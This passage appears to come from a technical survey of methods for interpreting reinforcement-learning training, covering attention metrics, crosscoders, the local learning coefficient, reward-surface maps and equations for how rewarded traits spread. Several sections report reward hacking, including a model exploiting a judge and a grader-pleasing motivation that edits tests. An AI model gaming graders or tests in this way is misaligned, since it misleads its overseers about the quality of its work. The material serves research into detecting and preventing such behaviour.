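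The criticism applies equally to numbers computed from the maps. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) proposes two such measures. Attention diversity is the spatial breadth of an agent's focus, and attention change rate is how much that focus shifts over time. One way to compute the change rate is to scale each map to sum to 1 and take half the sum of the absolute differences between successive maps. If the weight on four regions moves from (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), the result is 0.5. The maps must be computed on the same frames, or the number will also reflect differences between the images.

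Pandev trained five agents on ten CoinRun levels for a million steps each and made maps at five checkpoints. The maps covered 37.6% of the image for an agent with a curiosity bonus, which rewards it for states it cannot yet predict. They covered 31.5% for ordinary PPO and 28.1% for DQN. Broad coverage was not a sign of success, since PPO had the second-narrowest coverage but was one of the two agents with the highest rewards from the game.

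Pandev also compared how well organised the agents' internal representations were, but did so with a separate network trained on the frames each agent had collected. The scores therefore reflect where the agents went as much as what they learned. The study covered only ten levels of one game and made no interventions, so it supports using the metrics as an easy way to notice that something has changed between checkpoints, but not as measures of understanding.

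### Linking weight updates to training tasks

*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) examines changes in the weights directly. It trains agents on household tasks in the simulator ALFWorld, such as heating an egg and putting it away, and divides these tasks into subtasks. After each round of training, the method draws the policy network as a graph whose edges show how much each weight changed. A second network takes this graph as input and learns to predict how much the update improved the return on the subtask. An explainer then searches for the smallest part of the graph that preserves this prediction. Training shifts towards subtasks with a high predicted improvement.

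The highlighted parts increasingly overlapped with the units active when the agent was tested. Subtasks with shared requirements, such as opening a microwave and taking an apple out of it, also changed overlapping parts of the network. The agent succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 4% for plain PPO. A fairer comparison replaces only the explainer. With two existing explainers, the agent succeeded in 64% and 52% of trials, so the choice of explainer mattered.

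Gains on standard control tasks were much less consistent. Adding REVEAL-IT improved the final score in 11 of 18 combinations of algorithm and task, although those runs used 10% to 20% fewer steps.

The household result shows that the explanations are useful for ordering training tasks. Ao and colleagues did not remove or restore the highlighted weights to see which behaviour changed, so the result does not establish that those weights hold the skill in question. The size of an update is also a poor measure of its effect, because a large change to a weight has no effect if later layers do not use the unit it feeds.

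### Comparing features before and after RL

Recent work on language models uses crosscoders, which describe two models in a shared vocabulary. A crosscoder learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs the activations of both models from a few of them at a time. Each feature has one strength for a given token but two output vectors, one per model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compare the sizes of these vectors:

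$$\text{NRN} = \frac{\|d_{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|d_{\text{base}}\|_1 + \|d_{\text{tuned}}\|_1}$$

A value of 0.5 means both models share the feature equally, and 1 means only the tuned model has it. For example, a feature with size 3 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model has a value of 0.75.

The group trained two copies of the same base model on the same maths data, one by RL and the other by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. RL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 from 26% to 77%. It also raised accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions, which were not part of training, from 20% to 51%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 20%. Fine-tuning created many features that were nearly unique to the tuned model, whereas most features stayed close to 0.5 after RL.

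Shi and colleagues fitted a crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. Many of the same features stayed on the list from early in fine-tuning, whereas in RL the lists from consecutive checkpoints shared almost no features until near the end of training. They conclude that RL keeps reorganising features for longer than fine-tuning does.

That conclusion needs a control. RL produced few strongly specific features, so a top-50 list may be drawn from features that are nearly tied, and small fitting errors could change which ones are included. According to the paper, features from separately trained crosscoders also do not necessarily correspond. Fitting two crosscoders to the same RL checkpoint would show how much turnover the method produces by itself. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) avoids the matching problem by training one crosscoder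 on several checkpoints, though it studied pretraining, not RL.

Crosscoders can also exaggerate the differences between models by using features exclusive to one model to explain structure the models share. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reserves 6% of its features as shared to discourage this. It found that alignment training changed the chat-benchmark scores of one model family, SmolLM, comparatively little. The paper notes that such scores may not show whether training improved the model, barely altered it or damaged it internally.

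To choose features to intervene on, Shi and colleagues took the questions from five sets that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model on all five sets. They found 50 such features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and question set. Setting them to a high value in the base models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. The effects were in the same direction on two other benchmarks that were not used to choose the features.

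The features clearly affect the answers, but how the questions were selected makes the effects look larger. The RL model starts at 100% on these questions and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. Random guessing among four options would raise the base model's score to 25%, a larger gain than some of those reported. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen features with similar activity would show how much of the effect is specific to the features the group identified.

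### Which methods have passed a causal test

Edits to the trained network support two of these methods. The support is stronger for attribution on CoinRun, because each edit mainly impaired the response to one predicted object. The crosscoder features of Shi and colleagues passed a less selective test. REVEAL-IT and the concepts taught to a second agent proved useful elsewhere, but that does not test how the original network chooses its actions. There is still only correlational evidence for the fitted rules, the probes for human chess concepts, the attention metrics and the strategy clusters.

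Even the successful edits were made to finished agents or, for the crosscoders, finished models. To find out when a network started using a feature, a developer has to make the same edit at several checkpoints. Suppose removing a buzzsaw feature raises the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points at the third checkpoint and by 12 points at the fourth. Then the agent came to depend on the feature between those checkpoints, even if a probe could already detect it at the second. The developer should locate the feature separately at each checkpoint, because a direction that represents buzzsaws late in training may represent something else earlier. Removing a random direction of similar strength at each checkpoint would show whether the later network is simply more fragile.

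## Finding changes that a flat return hides

A return curve can stay flat while an agent gets much closer to solving its task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent earns a reward only if it gets every step right. An agent that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds in 0.08% of episodes. At 80% per step it succeeds in 1.2%, and at 95% in 36%. The improvement from 70% to 80% would hardly show on the return curve, but it would be clear in a log of per-step accuracy.

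Keeping such a log requires knowing the right steps, just as testing a feature at several checkpoints requires knowing which feature to test. A more ambitious aim is to find a number that changes as the agent learns, even when nobody knows in advance what it is learning.

### Hidden progress measures

Interpretability researchers call such a number a progress measure. It is computed from the network's internals and changes smoothly as a mechanism forms, so it can reveal the mechanism before behaviour changes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where this has worked best. A small network trained on modular arithmetic (addition on a clock face) soon gets the training examples right but stays near chance on unseen ones for a long time, then suddenly generalises. Researchers worked out the algorithm in the finished network, which uses trigonometric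 identities, and measured how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. It had grown gradually throughout the period when accuracy on unseen examples was near chance.

These researchers needed the finished network to build their measure, so it could not have helped anyone monitoring the run. The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids this problem because its definition does not depend on any particular mechanism.

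### What the LLC measures

The LLC measures how tightly a solution constrains the network's weights. Near a trained network, the weight settings with regret within $\varepsilon$ of that network's regret fill a volume that shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. If $\varepsilon$ becomes 100 times smaller, the volume becomes 10 times smaller when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 10 billion times smaller when $\lambda = 5$. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that many nearby settings do almost as well.

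With a single weight $w$ and a regret of $w^2$, the regret is below $\varepsilon$ when $|w| < \sqrt\varepsilon$, so the LLC is ½. With two weights and a regret of $(u+v)^2$, the good settings form a strip because only the sum matters, and the LLC is still ½. A direction in which regret rises only as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction that does not affect regret adds nothing. Multiplying the regret by 100 makes every slope steeper but leaves the LLC unchanged. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the LLC also stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, unlike ordinary measures of sharpness.

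### Free energy and sudden jumps

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses the LLC to predict which solution a Bayesian learner will favour. Elliott and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning. Their idealised learner spreads probability over all possible weight settings instead of taking gradient steps. After $n$ episodes, the probability of a setting $w$ is proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nG_n(w)}$, where $G_n(w)$ is the regret of $w$ estimated from those episodes. Those episodes can come from older policies, and the estimate adjusts for how likely the policy with weights $w$ would have been to produce them.

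The total probability near a solution depends on its regret $G$ and on how many settings around it do nearly as well. Settings within about $1/n$ of the solution's regret hold most of the probability, and their volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. The total is therefore about $e^{-nG}n^{-\lambda}$. Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy,

$$F = nG + \lambda \ln n,$$

and the learner favours the solution with the lowest $F$. Because $\ln n$ grows much more slowly than $n$, complexity matters most early on and regret matters most later.

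Compare a simple policy with a complex one that has less regret, by $\delta G$, but a higher LLC, by $\delta\lambda$. The learner switches from the simple policy to the complex one at the critical sample size $n^*$, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

For $\delta\lambda = 10$ and $\delta G = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 200 and $n^*$ is about 1,460 episodes. If $\delta G$ is only 0.01, the learner needs about 9,100.

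The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. With $\delta G = 0.05$, the simple policy's free energy is lower by $69 - 50 = 19$ after 1,000 episodes, which makes it about 200 million times as probable as the complex policy. After 2,000 episodes, the complex policy's free energy is lower by $100 - 76 = 24$, and the odds in its favor are tens of billions to one. Such a learner's return would stay flat and then jump, although only the amount of experience had changed.

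*Patterning* (2026) explains that when two policies have equal regret, the LLC alone determines which one the learner favours. After $n$ episodes, the odds are $n^{\delta\lambda}$ in favour of the simpler policy, where $\delta\lambda$ is how much lower its LLC is. In the corridor where the coin is always at the end, "go right" and "go to the coin" have the same regret. If the LLC of "go right" were lower by 2, a Bayesian learner would favour it by a million to one after 1,000 episodes.

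### A mouse, a cheese and three phases

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on a grid of 13 × 13 cells whose outer ring is wall. A mouse has to reach a cheese, and there are 14,520 ways to place the two in the 121 open cells, few enough to calculate the regret exactly. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which has no clipping, and they did not use a critic.

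The policy settled into one pattern, stayed there for a long time, and then changed quickly to the next. The group assigned checkpoints to phases automatically, by measuring how far the action probabilities in all states were from each pattern. They then estimated the LLC in 25 runs with different seeds:

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
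| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, as the theory predicts. A phase 2 mouse never moves down or right, so it can reach only 29% of randomly placed cheeses. Stopping training on that plateau would produce an agent that pursues the corner, much like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

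In every run, the LLC gradually fell during phase 3 while the policy and the regret barely changed. The parameters had therefore not converged, even though the objective and the policy more or less had. Elliott and colleagues think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Some link between the LLC and the regret is plausible, because a good policy has more to lose when its weights are disturbed. They rejected a straight-line relation between the average LLC and the average regret across the three phases ($p \approx 0.0001$), but their test leaves open a curved one. The decline in phase 3 is better evidence that the LLC does not simply mirror the regret. The overall size of the weights grew steadily throughout, so it does not explain either the jumps or the decline in the LLC.

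The group also recalculated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner. On those levels, phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret, so the return is the same in both, but the LLC often spiked or changed slope at the transition. This is their closest result to detecting a change that a flat return hides. However, the estimates were much noisier than the ordinary ones, and the change was visible on the normal regret curve because training included other cheese positions.

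The share of random cheese positions ($\alpha$) and the discount factor predicted when phase 2 would begin. The best fit was

$$\text{steps from phase 1 to phase 2} \approx -180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma},$$

with errors of at most 9.1%. For the main runs ($\alpha = 0.6$, $\gamma = 0.98$), this gives about 990 gradient steps. The formula is a summary of finished runs, however, and the LLC does not appear in it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped phase 2 altogether.

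### Estimating the LLC and what it costs

Nobody can calculate the volume directly in a large network. The usual estimator starts at a checkpoint $w^*$ and takes a random walk through nearby weight settings. Each step combines a small move that lowers regret, some random noise, and a pull back towards $w^*$. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\overline{G(w)} - G(w^*)\big),$$

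where the bar denotes the average over the walk and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the walk prefers low regret. Elliott and colleagues used $n\beta = 1{,}000$, so an LLC of 28 means that the walk raised the regret by 0.028 on average, and an LLC of 329 means 0.329. The unknown best return cancels in the subtraction, so average returns are enough. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the same estimator to language models, with prediction loss in place of regret.

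The formula counts constrained directions, however steep they are. If regret rises as $\tfrac12 a u^2$ in some direction and the pull is weak, the walk spreads until the variance of $u$ is $1/(n\beta a)$. Regret then rises by $1/(2n\beta)$ on average, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives a contribution of ½ for any $a$.

The method is sensitive to its settings. If the pull is too weak, the walk may find better policies, which trains the agent instead of measuring it. It may also reach policies that are no better than arbitrary ones, where regret cannot rise further. Too strong a pull makes the rise in regret so small that noise dominates.

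Each estimate used five walks of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels per step. One checkpoint therefore required 144 million levels, while a complete training run used about 78 million rollouts. An estimate took about five GPU-hours, and the training run took about three hours on one slightly older GPU. With six checkpoints in each of the three phases, measuring a run took about 90 GPU-hours, or 30 times the GPU time needed to train it.

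### How far the theory reaches

As Elliott and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has proved that gradient training behaves like the Bayesian learner. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the two can differ widely. In phase 2, the mouse misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes, which makes its regret about 0.37 higher than in phase 3. Together with an LLC difference of about 200, this gives a critical sample size of about 4,500 episodes, fewer than the 9,600 rollouts in a single gradient step. Yet the run they describe in most detail was still in phase 2 after 2,000 steps, or 19 million rollouts. The theory correctly predicted the order of the phases, but its formula does not predict their timing.

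The theorem also requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes are random. For example, a slot machine that pays 1 half the time has a best expected return of 0.5, and every winning episode exceeds that. For solutions that are not the best overall, such as phases 1 and 2, the theorem applies only if the variance of the regret estimates meets a further condition. The network must also be analytic, a strict form of smoothness that GELU units satisfy but the ReLU units in the test network do not.

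The experiment covered only one small grid and one network design, so it supports the LLC as a description of stages only in that setting. Whether other RL agents develop the same way is still unknown.

### Stability and controllability under a static reward

A much cheaper approach uses only recorded states and actions. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, treated the agent as a control system. Koopman theory describes a nonlinear system by a linear one with more variables. For each checkpoint, Redman fitted

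$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $z_t$ is built from the current state and a few earlier ones. $A$ describes how the motion continues by itself, and $B$ describes how the actions change it.

The largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$ measures stability. It is the factor by which the most persistent pattern of motion grows or shrinks at each step. At 0.98, the pattern shrinks to 36% of its size in 50 steps, and at 1.02 it grows to 2.7 times its size. Controllability is the rank of the matrix $[B, AB, A^2B, \dots]$ divided by the maximum possible rank, which is the share of independent directions that the actions can influence. Suppose $A$ multiplies two variables by 0.9 and 0.8. If the action pushes only the first, the columns are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0)$, so the rank is 1 out of 2 and controllability is 0.5. If it pushes both equally, the columns are $(1, 1)$ and $(0.9,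 0.8)$, so the rank is 2 and controllability is 1.

Redman trained 25 agents on CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agents learned with A2C, an actor-critic method without PPO's clipping, and Redman recorded 100 test episodes every 200 epochs. The reward barely changed over the first 1,000 epochs, but towards the end of that period the largest eigenvalue fell and controllability rose. Redman took this as a sign of hidden improvement and trained the agents for another 1,000 epochs. The reward began to rise after epoch 1,000 and was much higher by epoch 1,600.

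This was a real forecast, since the measures changed before Redman extended the runs. But it was only one forecast, with no control group of agents whose measures had stayed flat. PPO agents had already earned much higher rewards on the same task, so more training had a good chance of helping anyway. A useful next check is whether the agents with the largest early changes also improved first.

It is also hard to know in advance which change means progress. In LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, the better agents had a smaller largest eigenvalue, and Redman reads this as greater stability. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-link arm above a line, the better agents also had a smaller largest eigenvalue, but Redman reads this as the short-lived motion that a swing requires. The physics doesn't change during training, so a change in the fitted matrices reflects where the agent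 goes and how it acts there. The method also assumes a deterministic environment whose full state is visible.

### Maps of the reward surface

Other researchers have plotted the objective as a surface. They usually start from a trained network with weights $\theta$, choose two directions $\delta$ and $\eta$ in weight space, and plot the expected return at $\theta + a\delta + b\eta$ for a grid of values of $a$ and $b$. Ilyas and colleagues drew such surfaces to study PPO's gradients. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to 27 common environments, using random directions scaled so that each part of the network changed in proportion to the size of its weights.

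In the maps, easy control tasks had broad, smooth peaks. Atari games with rare rewards were mostly flat or extremely noisy, and in three of them the standard deviation of the return was often much larger than its average. For Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture, the maps also showed better policies close to the trained agent's, so a plateau in those games did not mean that the agent had found the best policy nearby.

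Sullivan and colleagues then replaced one random direction with the policy gradient, which they estimated from a million steps of experience. In many environments they found cliffs, where the return stays level or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. A2C often stepped off these cliffs into regions of low return, while PPO avoided them. A steady return curve doesn't show how close the policy is to a cliff.

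### Four views of an actor and its critic

Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, combine four plots to diagnose actor-critic training, in which one network chooses actions and another predicts their cost:

| View | What it plots |
|---|---|
| Critic landscape | The critic's error on the targets recorded during training, for a plane of critic weights |
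| Actor landscape | The cost that the final critic predicts, for a plane of actor weights |
| Actor trajectory | The main direction of change in the actor's weights, against time and TD error |
| State map | The TD error, against the main direction of variation in the states |

They tested the plots on four versions of a controller meant to steady a spacecraft after it captures debris, and all four failed. Adding stabilising techniques made the TD error smaller and smoother, but the thrusting torques stayed near their limits and the spacecraft never settled. Anyone who judged training by the TD error alone would have thought the later versions were working. The state maps were the most informative plots because they showed that the largest errors were in states near the end of a failure, when the spacecraft was far off target and rotating fast.

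Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the actor landscape, a wedge-shaped valley that is steep in one direction and almost flat in another. This explanation is plausible but untested, because there is no successful run to show whether a working controller would have a different valley. The actor landscape also plots the critic's predictions rather than the spacecraft's actual behavior, so errors in the critic carry over to the landscape.

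### What two dimensions leave out

A map shows only two of the million independent directions in which a network with a million weights can change. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in that space is typically about 0.001, so a random slice is almost perpendicular to the direction in which training moves. This is why the cliffs appeared only when Sullivan and colleagues plotted the gradient direction.

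A slice can also make a saddle look like a peak. Suppose the return curves downwards in 99% of a million independent directions and upwards, just as strongly, in the other 1%. The curvature along a random direction is close to the average over all of them, which is downward and 98% as strong as the curvature in any one of the downward directions. Nearly every random slice would therefore show a peak, even though the return could still increase along 10,000 of the directions.

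The choice of scale also matters. Sullivan and colleagues point out that any peak looks like a cliff if the axis covers a long enough distance and like a plateau if it covers a short enough one, so they scaled every gradient to the same length before comparing environments.

Liu and colleagues chose their planes by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the recorded weights varied most. Such a plane follows the path of training but can make the path look more directed than it was. In a high-dimensional random walk, the first component captures about 61% of the variance even though the walk has no preferred direction. The spacecraft controllers' figures of 86% to 97% are well above that, which indicates steady drift. However, the checkpoints still lie slightly off the plane, so their loss may differ from the height on the map.

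Distance on a map doesn't measure how much behaviour differs, either. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections moves the weights a long way without changing the policy. A small step can ruin the policy if it crosses a cliff, where return drops sharply.

### Early warning on large models

No one has yet shown that any of these measures gives reliable early warning on a large model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events after training, but have not used it to predict a transition.

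The estimates are harder to trust for large models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studied the language model Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints of its pretraining. Under standard settings, the random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the checkpoint. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull.

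Ji and colleagues therefore measured the curvature around each of the model's 144 components within a region where the predictions stayed the same. The task was to close nested brackets correctly. Changes in a component's curvature tracked changes in how much removing it affected the predictions (median correlation 0.51). But the correlation was almost as high (0.50) when they used the typical removal effect across the model instead of the component's own, so the curvature mostly followed a trend that all components shared. At the last checkpoint, ranking the components by an LLC estimate gave a similar order to ranking them by removal effect on artificial strings of brackets (correlation 0.64), but a much less similar order on natural text (0.16).

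The other methods are hard to use for different reasons. A Koopman fit needs a short list of variables, and there is no obvious way to get one from a language model's state, which is all the text so far. A map of 30 × 30 points takes 180 million steps for one checkpoint if each point gets 200,000 steps, the minimum that Sullivan and colleagues used.

Simpler geometric measures are practical to compute. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main direction of the weight changes at checkpoints 20 and 80. The similarity was around 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking. The drop could serve as a warning only if it came before the hacking, and comparing two fixed checkpoints can't establish that.

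Any new measure also has to do better than the signals developers already have. Verma writes that in most failed language-model runs, the entropy, the spread of rewards, the KL divergence or the gradient norm shows trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a statistical model that predicts reward hacking from the reward model's uncertainty and the policy's drift and output diversity. Given one case that led to hacking and one that did not, it rates the first as riskier 82% of the time. *SimHack* (2026) uses earlier reference runs to predict, before a new run starts, the step at which half of its rollouts will hack the reward. It found that the hacking rate before training does not determine that step.

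A fair test would choose the measure and its threshold before the run and count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose a jump in behaviour follows 5% of checkpoints, and a measure flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 checkpoints, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 70% of its alarms are false. An alarm with that error rate could justify saving more checkpoints and testing their behaviour, but would hardly justify stopping an expensive run.

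## Explaining why a behaviour became more common

Counting transcripts can show that a behaviour has spread, but not why. Suppose a coding model wrote a plan before its code in 25% of answers at one checkpoint and in 47% at a later one. The plans may have led to better code, or they may have appeared mostly in answers that were good for other reasons. Or the model may have picked up the habit from rewards on different tasks. These causes have different remedies, so a developer needs to work out which reward pressure was responsible. A first step is to calculate how fast a given pressure makes a behaviour spread.

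### How reward multiplies a trait's odds

The simplest case is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far it moves the action probabilities, not the weights. If every answer $y$ to a prompt has its own logit, one update adds $\eta A(y)$ to that logit, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ the advantage. The new probabilities are therefore

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\eta A(y)}}{Z},$$

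where $Z$ makes them sum to 1. Let $p$ be the share of answers with some trait, and let those answers have an advantage of $A_1$ and the rest $A_0$. Dividing the new share with the trait by the new share without it cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\eta g}, \qquad g = A_1 - A_0$$

Each update multiplies the trait's odds by the same factor. A trait at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which must grow 99-fold for it to reach 50%. If $\eta g = 0.1$, that takes $\ln 99 / 0.1 \approx 46$ updates.

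The trait takes 24 updates to get from 1% to 10%, and another 44 to get from 10% to 90%. A developer who samples a few dozen transcripts per checkpoint might miss the trait at first and then see it spread rapidly, although the pressure was constant.

When advantages vary among the answers with the trait, a small update changes the trait's share of answers, $p$, by approximately $\eta\,p(1-p)\,g$, where $g$ is now the difference between the average advantages of answers with and without the trait. To estimate $g$, the developer labels the trait in a sample of rollouts and compares answers to the same prompt. Comparing raw rewards across prompts can mislead. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones, whether or not it plans, but plans in 80% of its answers to easy prompts and only 20% of its answers to hard ones. With equally many prompts of each kind, answers with a plan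 succeed 74% of the time and those without succeed 26% of the time, even though planning makes no difference.

### Rare traits spread slowly

Ordinary policy gradients reinforce an answer only as often as the model produces it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a large open-weight language model, derives the consequence for GRPO. With $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the trait's log-odds,

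$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p).$$

Here $\kappa\eta$ is a single learning constant for the training recipe, and $g$ is the trait's reward advantage in units of the standard deviation within a group of answers. The extra factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny for a rare trait. The table compares the two rules, with the constants chosen so that both give the same speed when half the answers have the trait.

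| Starting share | Updates to reach 50%, natural gradient | Updates to reach 50%, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 33 |
| 1% | 46 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 2,530 |

A common behaviour is therefore not necessarily the best-rewarded one, because starting frequency can outweigh reward. Under the ordinary rule, a trait that starts at 0.1% needs about 1,700 updates to reach 50%, even if its advantage is 1.5 times the value in the table. A trait that starts at 10% with the table's advantage would reach 50% much sooner.

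Reflection AI wanted its model to decline questions it could not answer. The starting model rarely declined, so the company first fine-tuned it on examples of which about two thirds were refusals to guess. RL then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected reward for declining exceeds that for answering by $0.5 - q$, where $q$ is the chance of being right, so training favours declining only on questions where $q$ is below 0.5. Confident errors became rarer during training, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed roughly stable.

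An earlier version of this reward had five levels and gave different scores to confident and hedged answers. The policy learned to exploit the judge, which inferred confidence from the wording, so the company switched to three levels and told the judge to treat hedged answers as declining to answer.

### Traits that spread together

A trait can become more common without contributing anything to the reward. Suppose that, for the model whose planning rose from 25% to 47%, only running tests helps, so that answers with tests succeed 70% of the time and answers without them 40%. At the first checkpoint, the answers divide as follows.

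| | Runs tests | Runs no tests |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a plan | 20% | 5% |
| Writes no plan | 22.5% | 52.5% |

Answers with a plan succeed 64% of the time, compared with 49% for answers without one, so planning has a measured advantage of 15 percentage points. Under the natural-gradient rule, answers that run tests replace the others, and planning spreads only until it reaches its share among them, $20/42.5 = 47\%$. Answers that run tests succeed 70% of the time with or without a plan, so comparing only those answers would have shown that the advantage came from running tests.

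This comparison works only if it occurs to the developer that testing might be the hidden factor. It is safer to intervene, first by deleting the plans from finished answers and rescoring those answers, which shows whether the grader rewards the plan itself. If it doesn't, the plan may still improve the code that follows, so the next step is to have the model answer the same prompts with planning forbidden and compare the success rates.

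Traits can also spread from one kind of task to another because all tasks share the same weights. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) writes the expected change in an answer's probability as

$$\Delta\pi(y_i) = \eta\,\pi(y_i)\, f_i,$$

leaving out noise. The growth rate $f_i$ sums over the answers $y_j$ to all training prompts, each weighted by its probability, its reward signal and a coupling $K_{ij}$. The coupling measures how strongly an update on $y_j$ affects $y_i$. If $K_{ij}$ is large, a behaviour can become more common on prompts where nothing rewards it.

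Reflection AI trained a model on a set of tasks, some of which required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. Afterwards, the model also asked needless questions in ordinary conversation. The company added two penalties to the reward for conversations, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer, and the needless questions became less frequent. The timing makes the simulated-user tasks a plausible source, but a comparison run without those tasks would be stronger evidence. We can't infer the source from the penalties' success, because a penalty can suppress a habit regardless of its origin.

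Developers can also use this coupling deliberately. OpenAI used RL to train a model on a small amount of conversation data that tests traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and found evidence that this training can teach beneficial traits.

### Forecasts and decompositions

A selection equation is more convincing if it predicts a change before it happens. Reflection AI fitted the learning constant on one completed run, reused it for others, and took the remaining inputs from a few dozen scored groups of answers at step 0. For the reward itself, the same reasoning gives a rate of improvement of $\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards within a group, so progress slows as the answers become equally good. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in each part of the reward correlated with the actual gains at $r = 0.79$ (about 62% of the variance), compared with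 $r = 0.46$ (about 21%) for the starting model's pass@k alone.

The company also reports that the equation for behaviours correctly forecast whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company used such forecasts to choose filters and reward changes against unnecessary formatting and heavy use of templates, both of which a grader can recognise in a single answer. The forecast assumes that $g$ stays near its initial value, which is less likely for a behaviour that the model gets better at with practice.

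Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines the more general question of which training pressures make a trait more common. Published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, it introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework that describes these pressures quantitatively. TSD is meant to give researchers a common basis for testing arguments about trait rates, since these arguments have so far been mostly qualitative. Developers who know which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common can address that pressure directly. The researchers verified the framework empirically across RL pipelines and models.

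The terms of a decomposition may add up to the observed change simply because the mathematics guarantees it, as with the covariance between a trait and its advantage in an exact natural-gradient step. A decomposition is more useful if the size of a term predicts what happens when the developer removes the pressure it represents and trains again. In the planning example, the covariance correctly accounts for the initial rise in planning, but a developer who responded by rewarding plans would gain nothing.

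### From behaviours to motivations

The behavioural selection model applies the same logic to the patterns of thought behind an AI's behaviour. Training favours a pattern to the extent that the resulting behaviour gets the pattern reinforced, but how common the pattern becomes also depends on its prior likelihood. In this model, "motivation" means a regularity in how a system responds to inputs, which need not correspond to a mechanism inside the network.

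In the simplest version, the odds of a motivation after $t$ updates are its starting odds times $e^{\eta g t}$, much as Bayesian updating multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio. Compare a policy that does what users intend with one that does whatever the grader rewards. If the grader is always right, the two policies earn the same reward and their odds don't change. If the grader rewards the wrong answer on 5% of tasks, the second policy has an advantage of $g = 0.05$. With $\eta = 1$, its odds grow by a factor of about 22,000 in 200 updates, which turns odds of 1 to 10,000 into about 2 to 1.

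The calculation assumes that reward strengthens a motivation as a whole, but an update might strengthen only a narrow pattern such as "edit the test file when the tests fail", which is useless outside coding. *Physics of RL*, a set of toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward-seeking, formalises why diverse training might favour general patterns, provided that updates transfer between environments.

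A small example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments, with one update in each per round. A trick specific to one environment gains 0.01 in log-odds per round. A general pattern that works equally well everywhere gains the same 0.01 in each environment from that environment's own update. If a tenth of every update transfers to the other environments, the pattern also gains 0.001 from each of the other 99, for a total of 0.109 per round, about 11 times as much as the trick. Without transfer, both gain 0.01 per round.

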